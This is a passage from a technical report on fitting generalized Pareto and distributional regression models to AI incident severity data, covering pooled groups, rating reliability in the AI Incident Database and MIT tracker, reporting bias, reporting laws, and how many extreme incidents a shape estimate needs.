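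Raising the threshold reduces the shared-shape model's error in ranking the groups. At a threshold of $11 million, A's σ is 2.8 and B's is 6.4, so the group with the heavier tail also has the larger scale. But that threshold discards 99.8% of A's exceedances and 99% of B's.

### How the heavier group takes over pooled data

An analyst who doesn't record the type of deployment has to fit one distribution to the pooled data. The far tail of that data comes almost entirely from B, because B's exceedance probability falls much more slowly as the level rises. The table gives B's share of the incidents above each level, first when half of all exceedances come from B and then when only 1% do.

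| Excess above | B's share, starting from 50% | B's share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 43% | 0.8% |
| $10 million | 84% | 5% |
| $100 million | 99.96% | 97% |

Even when 99 of every 100 exceedances come from A, nearly all incidents with an excess above $100 million come from B. The true pooled probability of such an excess is then 2.4 in a million, which is about 29 times too high for A and about 97 times too low for B. It would be right for the company as a whole as long as the mix of deployments stayed the same, but companies would want a tail estimate when they are about to expand one kind of deployment. If B's share of exceedances grew from 1% to 10%, with the total unchanged, the pooled probability would rise nearly tenfold even if neither group changed.

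The pooled excesses also do not follow a GPD. *When does the mean excess plot look linear?* (2010) notes that a straight-line mean excess is a defining property of the GPD family. In the equal mix, the mean excess rises from $1 million at the threshold to $2.6 million at $2 million above it and $14 million at $10 million above it, so the line bends upwards. A single GPD fitted near the threshold would miss the steeper part. In real data, such a bend could indicate unrecorded groups, but the right-hand end of the plot is very noisy because it depends on the few largest incidents.

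Yang (2025), in *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions*, proves a general version of this result for covariates that change the tail index, 1/ξ. As the loss threshold rises, the covariates of incidents above it concentrate on the values with the smallest tail index, and hence the heaviest tail. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because a very large loss is much more probable under a heavy tail and is therefore strong evidence that the incident came from one. The concentration can be slow. If tail indices are spread evenly over a range, their average among losses above w times the smallest possible loss exceeds the minimum index by about 1/log w, which is still 0.14 when w is 1,000.

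This makes it harder to estimate how a covariate affects ξ. A regression needs incidents with different covariate values, and a higher threshold removes that variety. If each invented group had 1,000 exceedances, about three from B and probably none from A would have an excess above $20 million. In Yang's simulation, the tail index rose from 1.5 to 11.5 as a covariate rose from 0 to 1. Among the largest 0.5% of outcomes, the covariate's variance was about 4% of its original value. Yang shows that the regression can still work if there are enough exceedances to make up for the lost variation, but the estimates become less precise in the directions where the covariates vary less.

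### When only the scale changes

Distributional regression adds much less when a covariate multiplies all losses by the same factor. If some feature of the system doubles B's σ from 0.4 to 0.8 while ξ stays at 0.6, the mean excess doubles to $2 million. The chance of an excess above any given level becomes the earlier chance of an excess above half that level.

An excess above $2 million becomes 2.2 times as likely, one above $10 million 2.9 times, and one above $100 million 3.1 times. At higher thresholds, the factor approaches 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. The return period for $100 million drops from 214 to 68 years. This is a serious increase in risk, but an analyst who knows the family and has a good estimate of ξ can calculate it from the doubled mean.

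*Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression* (2025) uses such a model, with a constant ξ and a log link for σ. Each covariate then multiplies σ and the mean excess by the same factor, so the model is in effect a regression on the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution. Regression on the mean can therefore predict tails well, but it would fail with a lighter-tailed family. If the analyst assumed exponential excesses, doubling the mean from $1 million to $2 million would raise the chance of an excess above $100 million from e^(−100) to e^(−50), a factor of about 5 × 10^21 instead of 3.1. The model would understate that chance in both cases and greatly exaggerate the covariate's effect on it.

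Malavasi and colleagues argue that GAMLSS has an advantage over generalized linear models because it can identify which factors influence the tail of cyber losses. The advantage is large in the example of A and B. In the scale-only case, ξ does not vary, so estimating a separate equation for it adds noise to every estimated tail probability.

Some statisticians therefore rule out a varying shape. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes*, assume that far into the tail, covariates multiply the exceedance probability by a constant factor c, partly because the shape is the hardest feature of the tail to estimate. In the scale-only example, doubling σ makes c 3.2 times as large. A covariate that made exceedances 3.2 times as frequent, with σ unchanged, would have the same effect on c. Chen and Zhou's model cannot separate these two explanations, but both give the same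 yearly number of catastrophic losses.

Chen and Zhou applied the model to 8,423 car-insurance records with 42 covariates, using the 50 largest claims to learn which covariates mattered in the tail. More valuable vehicles had a higher risk of extreme claims, while city residents, managers and minivans had a lower one. The model was slightly better at predicting which records would be in the top 2%, with an average prediction error of 9.35, compared with 9.80 for a penalised logistic regression and 9.87 with no covariates. These results are decent evidence that covariates carry some information about large claims, but weak evidence for a constant shape, because the top 2% is not very extreme and, as Chen and Zhou acknowledge, the model still lacks a formal specification test.

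Yang's comparison of the two cases suggests an informal check, which is to see whether one group's share of the incidents keeps rising at higher levels. In the mix of A and B, which have different shapes, B's share keeps rising towards 100%. In an equal mix of incidents with σ at 0.4 and 0.8 and the same ξ of 0.6, the group with the larger scale accounts for 74% of excesses above $10 million and 76% of those above $100 million, and its share never goes much higher. Yang's simulations show the same contrast. When the covariate changed only the scale, its variance among the largest 0.5% of outcomes was still about 35% of its original value.

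Yang then looked at the dates of extreme daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The worst days cluster around financial crises, but they do not concentrate further into a single period as the losses get larger. This pattern fits a constant shape and a changing scale better than a varying shape, though Yang cautions that the check cannot formally distinguish the two. A model with one ξ may therefore be adequate for stock-market losses. Assuming one ξ is riskier for AI incidents, because they differ from each other in more ways than one index's daily returns do.

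## Preparing AI incident records for a severity model

Unlike the examples so far, AI incident records rarely give an exact loss and a known group for every incident. Most consist of news reports with severity ratings attached, and an unknown number of incidents are never recorded. To fit a GPD to these records, an analyst has to work out what loss each rating represents and how the missing incidents differ from the recorded ones.

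### What the databases contain

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts the AI Incident Database (AIID) among the most prominent collections of AI incidents. Members of the public submit reports, and editors screen them and group those about the same event under one incident ID. The database also accepts alleged harms (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*), so an entry does not prove that an AI system caused harm. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. From May to July 2026 the editors added 148 incident IDs, the last of which was Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

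The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AIID's reports by risk, cause, harm and severity. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Negligible covers incidents with little or no reported harm of that type, so an analyst can't treat a Negligible rating as a small loss.

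Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, describe an export of the tracker from 10 June 2026 that contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, because each of the ten original types of harm is rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

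The export also includes possible covariates, such as the year, the alleged developer and the domain of risk. The largest domain, malicious actors, has 567 incidents, and the smallest, socioeconomic and environmental harms, has 24. The ten top-rated incidents average fewer than two per domain across the seven domains, which is too few to estimate a separate ξ for each.

No one seems to have published a GAMLSS fit to AI incident severity. Giudici and colleagues use Gini indices, which measure how unevenly incidents fall across severity levels. These indices can rank types of harm by concentration, but they don't give the probability that an incident will exceed a given dollar loss or death toll.

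Fitting a GPD to the ratings requires numerical cut points between them. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives cut points for a related scale that the group used in a survey of experts. For financial loss, the boundaries are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, and the top level starts at $100 billion, which leaves losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. Applying these numbers to the export would be a mistake, because they would imply that ten recorded incidents had each cost at least $100 billion.

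### How far to trust a rating

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the ratings' reliability. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2.

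By the usual convention, a kappa of 0.31 is "fair" agreement. The reviewers may still have agreed on most ratings, because kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are the same. The pilot provides very little evidence about the top category. A random sample of ten incidents from the export would have only about a 6.5% chance of including any of the ten incidents rated 5 for direct financial harm.

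Several language models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for the tracker's day-to-day use, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, repeating its own classifications 94% of the time on average, though consistent classifications can still be wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and prompts. This could change the number of incidents at each rating even if no incidents are added, so a published fit should state which version of the ratings it used.

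Earlier spot-checks also suggest substantial error. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that roughly 20% of the incidents checked had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms than for quantitative ones, so ratings of financial losses may be among the more reliable. Human ratings are also an unreliable standard. According to *AI Harmonics*, AIID curators often give the same incident different severity ratings because they have incomplete information.

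Even rating errors that are equally likely in both directions distort a sparse top category. Suppose 100 incidents should be rated 4 and 10 should be rated 5, and the rater puts 10% of each group in the other category. The top category then has 19 incidents instead of 10, and 10 of the 19 should be rated 4. It nearly doubles because ten times as many incidents could be overrated as underrated.

The ten misclassified incidents also have the sectors and autonomy levels of less severe incidents, which blurs any real difference between groups. If the rater overrates harm more often in one sector than in others, the errors can create a difference where none exists.

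One remedy is to model the errors explicitly:

P(recorded rating j) = Σ_k P(recorded j, given true k) × P(true k)

The severity model supplies the probability of each true rating, but the error rates have to come from a sample of incidents that several people have rated carefully. The sample should include every incident rated near the top of the scale. Only ten incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm, so reviewing those would take a few people a few days. They would also need to check a sample of incidents with lower ratings, since some of those may belong at the top.

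### Turning ratings into intervals

Suppose that numerical cut points exist and the ratings are accurate. A rating then tells us that the loss lies between two known values. Write c_j for the lowest loss that earns rating j, and S(c | x) for the probability that an incident with covariates x reaches a loss of c. The probability of rating j is:

P(rating j | x) = S(c_j | x) − S(c_{j+1} | x)

The top rating has no upper cut point, so its probability is S(c_top | x). The logarithms of these probabilities replace the density terms ℓ_i in the log-likelihood, which is then called an interval-censored likelihood. The rest of the fitting method stays the same. The same model can include both exact losses and ratings, using a density for each exact loss and an interval probability for each rating.

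If the threshold u is one of the cut points, S(c | x) is the GPD probability of an excess above c − u, with σ and ξ depending on x. Starting the model above the lowest rating also avoids separating incidents with no financial harm from those with a little.

Suppose 40 incidents reach a cut point of $10 million and 10 of them reach $100 million, where the top category begins (the counts are invented). Under a pure power law, the chance of reaching a level ten times higher is 10^(−α), where α is the tail index. Setting this equal to 10/40 gives α = log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. The shape ξ is then about 1.7, so the mean is infinite.

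But this estimate relies heavily on the assumption of a pure power law. A GPD has two parameters, and these counts supply only one ratio. An exponential distribution, with ξ = 0 and σ = $65 million, also gives a 1 in 4 chance of reaching $100 million. The two curves fit the counts equally well, yet they disagree enormously about larger losses:

| Model of losses above $10 million | Chance of reaching $100 million | Chance of reaching $1 billion |
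|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail index 0.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Exponential, σ = $65 million | 1 in 4 | about 1 in 4.2 million |

The trouble comes from the open-ended top category, where an incident that cost $101 million and one that cost $50 billion contribute the same term to the likelihood. Splitting the category at $1 billion would help, because the power law predicts that two or three of the 40 incidents would be above that amount, while the exponential predicts none. Looking up the actual losses of the ten incidents in the top category would be better still, and is a manageable amount of work.

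Label errors also change the implied tail index. If five of the ten incidents in the top category belong one category lower, the index rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If instead five incidents from the category below belong in the top one, it falls to 0.43. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

Without numerical cut points, ξ can't be estimated. Suppose a model fits the ratings with severity Y and some set of cut points. If we square both Y and the cut points, every incident keeps its rating and the model fits equally well, but the tail index is half as large. An ordinal regression can still show whether incidents in one sector tend to get higher ratings than those in another, which is enough for setting priorities, the aim of *AI Harmonics*.

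### What selective reporting does to the tail

Large harms are more likely to make the news than small ones, and this alone can make the recorded tail heavier than the true one. Suppose true losses follow a power law with tail index α, so that their density is proportional to y^(−α−1). Suppose also that the chance of an incident being reported grows as y^a. Multiplying the two gives the density of the recorded losses:

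recorded density ∝ y^(−α−1) × y^a = y^(−(α−a)−1)

This is also a power law, but its tail index is α − a. It can hold only up to the severity at which the probability of being reported reaches 1. Above that severity, every incident is recorded and the tail index is α again.

For example, let α be 1.5 and a be 0.5. If the database captures 1% of incidents that cost $10,000, it captures 10% of those that cost $1 million and all of those that cost $100 million or more. Below $100 million, recorded losses appear to have a tail index of 1 and hence an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. An analyst who extrapolated from them would estimate that 1 in 100 incidents above $100 million exceed $10 billion, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000.

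The consequences are worse for a regression, which can mistake differences in reporting for differences in severity. Suppose two sectors have the same true tail index of 1.5, but *a* is 0.5 for consumer products and 0.2 for software that companies use internally. The recorded tail indices are then 1.0 and 1.3, and an analyst who fits a GAMLSS would conclude that ξ differs between the sectors. More data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in this false conclusion. If journalists instead missed the same share of incidents at every size, the estimated rate would be too low but the severity distribution would be correct.

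The records alone determine only the difference α − a. Raising the threshold to a level above which reporting is complete would solve the problem, but nobody knows that level for AI incidents, and it may not exist for some kinds of harm. For example, a company may settle a large claim confidentially. If the largest losses are the most likely to stay secret, a is negative and the recorded tail is lighter than the true one.

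There is good evidence that reporting is uneven, but not about how it varies with severity. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched earlier local coverage and added a group of older incidents. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a place.

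Driverless car incidents can be compared with official data, because California requires companies testing the cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the monthly number of AIID incidents with the number of official collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation is only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raises it to at most 0.20. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Media coverage surged while Cruise's collisions in the official record fell to almost zero. Estimating a would require matching individual collisions across the two sources and checking whether the more severe ones were more likely to appear in the AIID.

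The comparison is inexact because the AIID series includes incidents outside California and some involving driver-assistance systems. It still gives reason not to assume that voluntary reports track the underlying events.

### Reporting laws and missing losses

Mandatory reporting could in principle remove much of this bias. If a law requires reports of all losses above v, the records are complete above v and contain nothing below it. The analyst can set the GPD threshold at v, or divide each incident's density by the probability of passing the legal threshold that applied to it. The second method can combine records from countries or periods with different thresholds in one model. Ignoring the thresholds would make the jurisdictions with the lowest ones look the safest, because their records include smaller incidents.

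The thresholds in current AI laws are poorly suited to a severity model. As of April 2026, according to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 uses thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are clear, but very few incidents will reach them. In the earlier invented example, with 20 incidents a year above $1 million and σ at $2 million, an incident passes $1 billion about once every 25 years if ξ is 1, and about once every 3,100 years if ξ is 0.5. The injury threshold also complicates a model of financial loss, because an incident with many injuries and little property damage would qualify.

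The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in mostly qualitative terms. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a 2025 proposal for recording incidents, quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a $500,000 loss is "serious", so there is no definite v to put into the likelihood.

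DORA, the EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms, is a more useful template. Gomez and colleagues list criteria that include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and a financial impact above €100,000. A €100,000 threshold would leave far more exceedances to analyse than a $1 billion one.

Researchers may never see the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to consolidate or publish the AI Act reports, and that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, requires public disclosure.

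Many public records include no loss figure. Of the first 122 incident titles in Atherton's roundup, seven mention a sum of money. The smallest is about $2,000, which a resident of Indore, India, lost to a scammer who used a synthetic voice. The largest is $75 million, but this is the total income of scam networks linked to an AI platform, not the loss from one incident. The underlying reports may contain more figures.

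An analyst should not replace a missing loss with zero. If a report supports only a range, such as "between $10,000 and $1 million", the incident can enter the likelihood as an interval. Dropping incidents without a stated loss is another form of selective reporting. If the chance that a report states the loss y grows as y^b, the apparent tail index falls by b as well, to α − a − b. The analyst should also label losses alleged in a lawsuit separately from those confirmed by a court or an auditor.

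### Many small harms with one cause

The tail also depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose a faulty billing agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $200 each. If the overcharges are recorded as one incident, the $2 million loss exceeds a $1 million tail threshold, but if each is recorded separately, none of them comes close to it.

How the AIID groups events into incidents varies with the material it receives. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 wrongful bans by Discord's automated moderation system, while several sets of synthetic videos about Kosovo's politicians each have their own ID. Both choices make sense for a library of incidents, but a severity model requires one rule for grouping events.

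Gomez and colleagues tested how well eight reporting criteria would detect ten real incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, while the images together would rate a 4 or 5. DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, but SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision.

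For catastrophic risk, severity is usually best measured by combining all the harms that share a cause, because a shared defect is one of the main ways an AI system could do enormous damage. If the harms enter the model separately, the standard likelihood treats them as independent, so fifty large losses from one defect would count as fifty pieces of evidence about ξ when they are closer to one. The record should still keep the individual harms so that another analyst can group them differently.

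Some harms do not occur as discrete events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This figure describes users' condition and does not establish that ChatGPT caused it. Even if ChatGPT did cause it, there would be no start date or natural boundary to define an incident. A model of how the rate changes over time suits such harms better than a severity distribution.

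### Counts, weights and miles

Severity could be measured in people harmed instead of dollars. Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to search incident reports and assign each match a range for the number of harms. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AIID, they found two matches for 2024, with two harms, and 12 matches for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

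Putting those ranges straight into an interval-censored likelihood would give a meaningless result. Of the 12 matches, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite stories about many users or chatbots. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all of the harms. Fitting a GPD to them would count each as one gigantic incident and produce an extremely heavy tail, but they are estimates of how common a problem is. Removing composite stories and duplicates from a similar database run by the OECD left three cases for 2025, with four harms. The method is promising for collecting ranges, as long as a person checks what each match describes.

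Severity weights are less useful than they look. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* assigns a weight to each of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025:

| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

The researchers chose the weights, so a GPD fitted to them would partly describe that choice. Changing the 10 to a 20 would make the tail heavier with no change in the incidents. The underlying ratings come from a field for national-security impact and also appear to measure the wrong thing. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 are not rated Severe, and one of the three incidents rated Substantial is a dispute over how Tesla described its driver-assistance software. The paper recommends an established crash scale that runs from property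 damage through several grades of injury to death. That scale would be clearly better, although its top category would still group crashes that kill one person with crashes that kill fifty.

Driverless cars have unusually good exposure data. California recorded 23.4 million autonomous test miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents in the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over this period, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The rate is approximate because some of the incidents involved Teslas under human supervision, whose miles are not in California's total.

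Miles driven help to estimate the rate of incidents, but not σ or ξ. The number of people nearby limits the severity of a single robotaxi crash, while one failure of a trading system or hacking agent can spread much further. Even an excellent model of robotaxi crashes would therefore help little in estimating the tail for those systems.

### A minimum record

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* finds no standard way of documenting AI incidents in the sectors it covers. A record that could support a severity model would need at least these fields:

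| Field | What to enter | Why the model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and cause | One ID for the event and another for any shared defect or campaign | To group related harms and allow for dependence |
| Severity | The lowest and highest plausible loss, in dollars of a stated year or in numbers of people | To supply an exact value or an interval |
| Evidence | Whether the loss is confirmed, estimated or alleged, and who or which model rated it | To estimate label error |
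| Dates | When the event happened, when it was reported and when the loss figure was last updated | To allow for late reports and growing losses |
| Route into the database | Voluntary or mandatory, with any reporting threshold | To correct for incidents that had no chance of inclusion |
| Covariates | Sector, autonomy and other features, as they stood before the event | To fit the equations for σ and ξ |
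| Exposure | Yearly usage for each combination of sector and autonomy level | To estimate the rate of incidents per unit of use |

Some of this already exists in the CSET annotations hosted by the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that these annotations separate tangible from intangible harms, and harms that have occurred from those that may occur later. They also include the sector and the system's autonomy at the time of the incident. But they cover only a fraction of the database. Its summary of the annotations lists 59 entries for information and communication, 21 for transportation and storage, and 4 for financial and insurance activities.

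The timing of the covariates matters because someone who already knows that an incident was a disaster may rate the system as more autonomous than they otherwise would, which would create a link between autonomy and severity. A reviewer who sees only a description of the system could rate its autonomy without this bias.

Because of reporting delays, the most recent months in any export are likely to be incomplete. For the 75 vehicle incidents, the average gap between event and report was 170 days. If severe incidents reach the news sooner than mild ones, the latest records will also look more severe on average than they will a year later.

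Exposure is probably the hardest field to fill, but an analyst can estimate σ and ξ without it if the loss ranges are sound and the analyst knows how incidents entered the database. Estimating how many large incidents to expect after deployment doubles does require usage figures.

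## How many extreme incidents a shape estimate needs

Even complete records with exact losses would leave ξ uncertain, because only the incidents above the threshold go into its estimate. For a GPD fitted by maximum likelihood to n exceedances, without covariates, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is approximately:

standard error of ξ = (1 + ξ)/√n

At ξ = 0.6, the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.23 with 50 exceedances and 0.51 with 10. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 256 exceedances, and each further halving takes four times as many.

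In *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) prove that the formula holds for large samples under three conditions. The losses must be independent draws from one distribution, ξ must be above −0.5, and the threshold must be high enough that the error from using a GPD is negligible compared with the sampling error. In small samples the estimate can be badly biased, and Belzile and Davison recommend at least 20 or so exceedances. Their simulations show that maximum likelihood performs worse once ξ reaches 0.5. They consider tails this heavy rare in applications, but the cyber and banking losses described earlier often have them.

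So the standard error of 0.51 for ten exceedances is only a rough guide. Ten is the number of incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm in the AI Incident Tracker. Taken at face value, the standard error gives a 95% interval of −0.39 to 1.59 around a shape estimate of 0.6. That range includes both tails with a hard upper limit and tails with an infinite mean.

The formula does well with more data. Pacifici and colleagues estimated ξ for European climate disasters. They got 0.40 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.68) from 118 extreme economic losses and 0.49 (0.17 to 0.91) from 67 extreme death tolls. These intervals are 0.51 and 0.74 wide, and the formula predicts widths of 0.51 and 0.71.

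### From an error in ξ to an error in risk

A modest error in ξ becomes an enormous one far out in the tail. Take group B from the invented two-group example, with σ = $0.4 million and 20 exceedances a year, and suppose that 50 exceedances give an estimate of ξ = 0.6. The 95% interval for ξ is about 0.16 to 1.04. With σ held at 0.4, the ends of that interval imply very different risks:

| ξ | Chance of an excess above $100 million | Return period |
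|---|---|---|
| 0.1565 | about 1 in 18 billion | 880 million years |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 4,300 | 214 years |
| 1.0435 | about 1 in 208 | 10 years |

The probabilities span more than seven orders of magnitude. Holding σ fixed exaggerates this range, because a low ξ usually comes with a larger σ, which makes very large losses somewhat more likely.

Profile likelihood is a better method. For each candidate value of the tail probability, the analyst finds the best-fitting pair of σ and ξ among those that produce that value. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For a typical sample of 50 from group B, approximated by using the expected log-likelihood, the interval runs from roughly 1 in 5 million to 1 in 150, or return periods of about 240,000 years to 8 years. This is far narrower than the table suggests, but still too wide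 to set an insurance premium or a safety standard.

Profile intervals can be asymmetric, which is an advantage. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) fits a GPD to 142 exceedances of daily rainfall in coastal Venezuela. It estimates one measure of extreme rainfall at 148 mm, with an interval of 109 to 247 mm, so the upper limit is about two and a half times as far from the estimate as the lower limit. The paper warns that a symmetric interval could lead to severe underestimation of the risk. An earlier fit to the data up to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for the rainfall that caused the 1999 Vargas disaster.

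Simulation is more practical than the formula when a regression has many coefficients. The analyst draws several thousand artificial samples from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and looks at the spread of the resulting tail probabilities. This also reveals small-sample bias, which the formula does not account for.

### Telling two groups apart

Distributional regression needs more than one good estimate of ξ, because it has to detect differences between groups. For two groups of equal size, the number of exceedances needed in each is approximately:

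n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 + ξ_A)² + (1 + ξ_B)²] / (ξ_B − ξ_A)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For the invented groups, with ξ of 0.2 and 0.6, the required sample is 7.85 × 4/0.16, or about 196 exceedances per group. Distinguishing ξ of 0.2 from 0.4 would take about 667 per group.

These counts include only incidents above the threshold. If the threshold is at the 90th percentile, 392 exceedances require about 3,900 incidents with usable loss figures. The tracker's June 2026 export had 1,498 incidents, with ratings instead of loss figures.

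The groups will rarely be the same size. If one exceedance in ten comes from the heavier-tailed group, the total number of exceedances needed rises from 392 to about 1,330. Harms that share a cause also provide less information than the same number of independent harms.

With 50 exceedances per group, the test has only a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 in shape. The differences it does detect are exaggerated, because an estimated difference must be at least 0.55 to be significant at that sample size. Reporting only the significant covariates therefore overstates their effects.

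Each further covariate splits the data. Three yes-or-no covariates define eight combinations, so 196 exceedances in each would require 1,568 in total. An additive model needs fewer, because it assumes that a covariate shifts the equation for ξ by the same amount whatever the values of the others. Yoshida recommends additive models for this reason when there are many covariates. But the assumption may be false, since autonomy could matter much more in trading than in customer service. And if nearly all highly autonomous systems are in one sector, it will be hard to separate the effect of autonomy from that of the sector, even with an additive model.

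### The threshold as a source of data

Lowering the threshold is the obvious way to get more exceedances, but it can bias ξ by letting in ordinary incidents.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents with known losses and ξ is 0.6. Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile doubles the exceedances from 50 to 100 and cuts the standard error from 0.23 to 0.16. If the higher threshold has no bias, the lower one reduces the typical total error as long as its bias is smaller than 0.16. A bias of that size is hard to detect with so little data.

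Belzile and Davison tried many threshold-selection methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. The table shows four of the resulting thresholds, with maximum likelihood estimates. The standard errors come from the formula above.

| Threshold | Exceedances | Estimate of ξ | Standard error | 100-year rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 mm | 663 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 109.5 mm |
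| 22.5 mm | 332 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 114.8 mm |
| 37.9 mm | 100 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 124.6 mm |
| 53.1 mm | 34 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 117.4 mm |

The estimate of ξ triples and then falls back, while the estimate of 100-year rainfall varies by only 14%. The rainfall records cover well over 100 years, so this estimate requires little extrapolation. An estimate for a catastrophe much larger than any recorded AI incident would be far more sensitive to ξ.

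A common way to choose the threshold is a stability plot, which shows the estimate of ξ at many thresholds. Pacifici and colleagues compared fits to between 10 and 200 of the largest losses and chose 118, in a range where the estimate was steady. However, neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so a plot can look steady even when the model is wrong. When few losses exceed the threshold, the error bars are so wide that almost any threshold looks acceptable.

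No method performed best in all of Belzile and Davison's simulations, and they doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because the change from ordinary to extreme losses is usually gradual. The standard error also treats the threshold as known. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, account for uncertainty about the threshold when estimating high percentiles. Analysts of AI incidents should at least repeat the fit at several thresholds and show all the results.

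### Precision from a stricter tail model

Another option is to assume that the tail follows a pure power law from the threshold upwards, which leaves no separate σ to estimate. The Hill estimator makes this assumption and estimates ξ by dividing each exceedance by the threshold and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. This reduces the standard error to about ξ/√n, or 0.085 for 50 exceedances at ξ = 0.6, compared with 0.23 for the GPD.

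This difference can determine whether the mean appears finite. Albrecher and Beirlant fit a power law to the 50 largest of 1,500 liability claims and obtain ξ = 0.67. If we ignore the few claims whose full size is unknown, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.86, which excludes an infinite mean (ξ ≥ 1). If a GPD gave the same estimate, its interval would be about 0.21 to 1.13, so the mean could be infinite.

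For the Padua rainfall, most power-law estimates of the shape were between 0.2 and 0.4, well above most of the GPD estimates. Estimates of the 100-year rainfall ranged from 48 to 348 mm depending on the method used to choose the threshold, so the smaller standard errors were badly misleading.

### Borrowing from other groups

The simplest way for groups to share information is to use the single ξ described earlier, but small samples can't test well whether the covariates leave tail-heaviness unchanged. Pacifici and colleagues refitted their model in moving windows of about 800 disasters and found no evidence that ξ changed over time. But each window held only about 40 extreme losses, which implies a standard error of about 0.22 for ξ, and about 16 extreme death tolls, so they could have missed even a considerable change.

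A penalty can pull the shape estimates toward a common value without requiring them to be equal. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022), a method that uses decision trees to predict σ and ξ from covariates, subtracts λ(ξ(x) − ξ₀)² from the log-likelihood, where ξ₀ is the estimate from all the data together. A very large λ forces every ξ(x) to equal ξ₀, and a small one lets them vary freely. The penalty has the same effect as assuming, before seeing the data, that ξ(x) is normally distributed around ξ₀ with a standard deviation of 1/√(2λ) (a normal prior). Setting λ to 12.5 means assuming that the shapes typically differ from ξ₀ by about 0.2.

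Partial pooling adjusts the amount of borrowing to each group's data. In its simplest form:

pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall estimate

w = v/(v + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and v is the variance of the true shapes across groups. Suppose the overall ξ is 0.4, the true shapes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one sector's own estimate is 0.6. With 10 exceedances, w is 0.14 and the pooled estimate is 0.43. The pooled estimate rises to 0.49 with 50 exceedances and 0.55 with 200.

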